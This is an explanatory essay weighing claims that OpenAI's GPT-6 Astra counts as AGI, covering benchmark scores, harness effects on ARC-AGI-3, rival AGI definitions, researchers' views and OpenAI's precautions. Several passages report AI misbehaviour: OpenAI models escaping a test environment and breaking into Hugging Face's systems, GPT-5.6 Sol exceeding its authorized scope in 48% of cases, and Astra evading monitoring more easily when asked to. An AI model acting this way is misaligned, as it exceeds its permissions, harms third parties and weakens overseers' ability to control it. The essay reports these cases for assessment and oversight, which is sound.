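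Huang had already declared AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). He has an obvious commercial interest in declaring it, and his post about Astra also mentioned the next 400,000 chips coming online. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that he and Nvidia had previously defined AGI as a system that gets top-tier scores on professional and standardized exams.

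But neither man's September statement specified a definition, test or threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out on September 10. The society, a research association with its own AGI conference and journal, therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found that none of these tests was generally accepted.

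### Astra's scores

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with several rivals, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A dash means OpenAI gave no score.

| Test | Kind of task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grid puzzles | 95.0% | 92.5% | 90.0% |
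| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 59.3% | 53.6% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

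Astra scored near the maximum on one of the hardest mathematics tests but well under half on office workflows. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on the combined index, so an AGI threshold set at Astra's index score would also have counted Claude Fable 5.1 as AGI.

### Why one test gave two results

Astra's most publicized score was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference.

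A model plays these games through a long series of separate requests, and the harness (the software around the model) determines what carries over from one request to the next. In the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote. The other harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so Astra could build on its earlier work.

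| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored almost perfectly with OpenAI's features, even at the lowest effort settings, but scored far lower without them, no matter how much it reasoned.

OpenAI's announcement lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in a footnote that it changed two settings for Astra and that the changes don't specifically target this test. But Sol's 7.8% came from the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, as The Decoder had reported in August. A fairer comparison is 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still about an eightfold improvement.

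With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, even once AI could finish the games. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When it launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world.

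Other systems soon caught up. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three versions of ARC-AGI. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 99.09% on the third version, and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. If a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 were the threshold for AGI, three companies would have crossed it within eleven weeks, but OpenAI wouldn't have crossed it with either model if the score had to come from the standard setup.

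### Applying each definition

The definitions call for different evidence, and for several of them most of that evidence doesn't exist.

| Definition | Evidence needed | Evidence about Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition | Success in many kinds of environment | Extensive, but mostly from tasks with clear answers | More capable than its predecessor; no threshold for AGI |
| Ability plus autonomy | Expert-level work in most fields without supervision | Good for software, weaker elsewhere | Not shown |
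| Comparison with people | Human and AI results on the same broad range of tasks | Mostly missing | Unknown |
| Learning efficiency | Speed of learning new skills, allowing for prior knowledge | Strong for one kind of game; prior knowledge unmeasured | Unresolved |
| Economic effect | Performance in most paid work, or its effects | Very limited | Not shown |

Under the broad definition, Astra clearly ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored higher on every capability test in the announcement for which OpenAI gave both results, so the ranking holds however those tests are weighted. OpenAI chose the tests, and some are internal, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. Whether Astra ranks above Claude Fable 5.1 depends on the weights, because Astra was better at mathematics and office workflows but worse at expert academic questions. Neither comparison shows whether Astra is an AGI, because the broad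 definition has no threshold.

Aguirre's definition sets a threshold, the level of top human experts, and applies it to autonomy as well as ability. METR's time horizons suggest that Astra can do about a week of software work alone, but its scores on office and professional tasks are much less impressive. OpenAI also limits how independently Astra acts. When a user doesn't answer a question, the model may carry on with sensible assumptions, but it is supposed to wait for an answer before making consequential decisions. These limits are weak evidence of how well Astra would work without them.

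Astra also illustrates why Ngo wanted to separate ability from motivation. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorized scope when its task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none, although Astra was the better hacker. A higher capability score would not have predicted that change in behavior.

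Astra is harder to compare with people than its launch scores suggest. Morris and colleagues would need to know how skilled adults perform on most kinds of non-physical work, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't report. The launch also didn't include a profile of Astra across the ten cognitive faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose. The AGI Society found that some proposed aspects of general intelligence hadn't been tested directly on Astra. Even for Turing's imitation game, the Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

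Whether Astra meets the standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues could depend on what counts as memory. They gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work when its context fills up, which Hendrycks and colleagues might call a workaround. Brockman told Stratechery that how a system remembers is a detail, and that what matters is whether it can learn from its users and adapt to them. He thought writing things down had worked far better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Brockman's approach seems right for judging what a system can do, provided that testers check whether the notes function as memory in practice.

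Astra's strongest case for being AGI is its learning efficiency. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Astra learned these games with less experience than most people needed. But "any skill" covers far more than turn-based games, and measuring experience by counting actions leaves out prior knowledge and computation. ARC Prize paid human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's run at 99.9% cost almost $19,000 for the whole set.

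OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The launch results don't show that Astra does this, and its score of 41.4% on office workflows is a reason for doubt, even without a human score for comparison. A model released that week also could not yet have had effects comparable to the industrial revolution. Karnofsky's more detailed definition would allow a verdict before such effects appeared, but only with evidence that Astra could take over most jobs or the work of scientists.

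### Four researchers, four verdicts

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived before Astra. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time already qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He told Musser that predicting the next word requires a lot of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters language can take on an unlimited range of tasks. People who lose language through brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess, but he thinks language models have no such separation between language and other abilities. His definition requires little skill, so knowing that a system meets it is little help in judging how dangerous the system is.

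Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness reaches the opposite conclusion because he cares about how a system learns. He told Musser that a truly intelligent machine shouldn't have to read the whole internet or use huge amounts of computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a person, read less and still learn better. Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't satisfy him, since the model had all that training before its first game.

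Ben Goertzel used Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His experience is some evidence, but the model's mathematical results count against generalizing from it. Mathematicians had recently proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are no more than 240 apart, and Astra helped reduce that to 186. It also improved part of a result on large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. People may disagree about whether this work is creative, but few could have done it on their own.

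In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus called the model a genuine advance but not proof of AGI. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He felt vindicated when Astra recorded the rules of the games in its own compact notation. His main question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

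In 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks for a bet about AI, and they regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. His doubts are therefore easier to resolve, by testing Astra on the tasks, than the disagreement between Agüera y Arcas and Bach. They disagree about whether an AGI has to learn from less data, which no further score would decide.

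### A model, or a model with its tools

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from the same model with different software, or harnesses, around it, as The Next Web noted in its headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. When the same issue came up with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the surrounding setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that a common setup makes comparisons between companies fair. Both points are right, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

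ARC Prize also tested Astra in a more elaborate setup where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize describes Astra's results in this setup as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

The standard score is more useful for deciding which company has the best model, but it is the wrong score for judging the harm Astra could do, because an attacker would run it with the best software available. Even the higher score, obtained with better software, is a minimum, since someone may later find a setup that works better.

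Changing the product can also change a system's autonomy. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about "dots" to Astra's system card, the document that describes its safety testing. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra. A definition that includes autonomy could therefore count Astra as AGI when it runs a dot but not when it answers a question in ChatGPT.

One model can also get credit for the work of several. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. As the AGI Society stressed, a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalized and verified it. The proof is therefore evidence of the combined abilities of OpenAI's systems rather than of Astra's alone.

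### General ability spread across many systems

A group of AI systems might be general even if no single member is. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. It argues that such a system may first emerge as a "patchwork" of agents that are not AGI individually but have complementary skills and tools.

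Suppose a customer wants a new medical device. One agent can search the scientific literature, another can design circuits, a third knows the regulations, and a fourth can hire a factory. None of them could finish the project alone, but together they might.

The paper describes two ways this could happen. Agents could act as a unit, as people do in a corporation, perhaps by forming a fully automated firm. Or they could trade in a market without anyone directing them. Prices would carry information between them, as they do between people in financial markets, and the market as a whole could do things that no participant could.

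Human organizations make the idea plausible. *From AGI to ASI* attributes their collective intelligence mainly to parallel work and specialization. A thousand copies of one model could share out a large job, but if they all had the same blind spot, adding more copies wouldn't remove it, though adding different specialists might. Coordination also takes effort, and Ngo's argument that one jointly trained system would be more efficient is still a reason to doubt that a patchwork would come first.

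The broad definition can cover an automated firm, since researchers can treat the whole firm as one agent and measure how well it achieves its goals. The definition is harder to apply to a market, which may have powerful effects without having a goal of its own, so there may be no obvious way to measure its success.

Comparisons with people also become less clear. A group of AI agents might outperform any individual person and still be less capable than a human company. For control, the company is often the better comparison, since the people defending a power grid also work in teams.

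### What OpenAI's precautions depended on

OpenAI's main precautions for Astra followed from tests of its hacking ability. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could no longer rule out a Critical cyber rating. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release for more safety testing. Before launch, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would initially have access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities.

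OpenAI's *Safety overview* confirmed the Critical rating at launch and gave it as the reason for stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, whether from misuse or from the model itself. The company also isolated Astra more strictly and encrypted saved copies of it. The public version refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, but it can still review and help fix code.

In other tests, Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol when evaluators explicitly asked it to evade monitoring, partly because it could solve problems with fewer written steps. OpenAI considered this decline in monitorability serious and made better monitoring a research priority. It also runs classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop activity that looks unauthorized. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that later that month, OpenAI abandoned the planned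 release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

None of these decisions required anyone to judge whether Astra was an AGI. The main text of the launch announcement uses the term only in the names of the ARC-AGI tests. If Brockman had told reporters that AGI was still ten years away, OpenAI would have had the same reasons for restricting the model. The charter's promise to help a rival project does depend on AGI, but Brockman was talking about OpenAI's own work. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether he was officially declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer affected the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level concept.

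OpenAI describes the Critical rating in terms of what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so the rating applies to the model together with its tools. The choice of what to test mattered, because OpenAI might have found much less to worry about if it had tested the model without them. Similarly, the agents in a patchwork might each fall below the Critical threshold but together be able to break into a well-protected network, and testers would find this out only by running them as a group.
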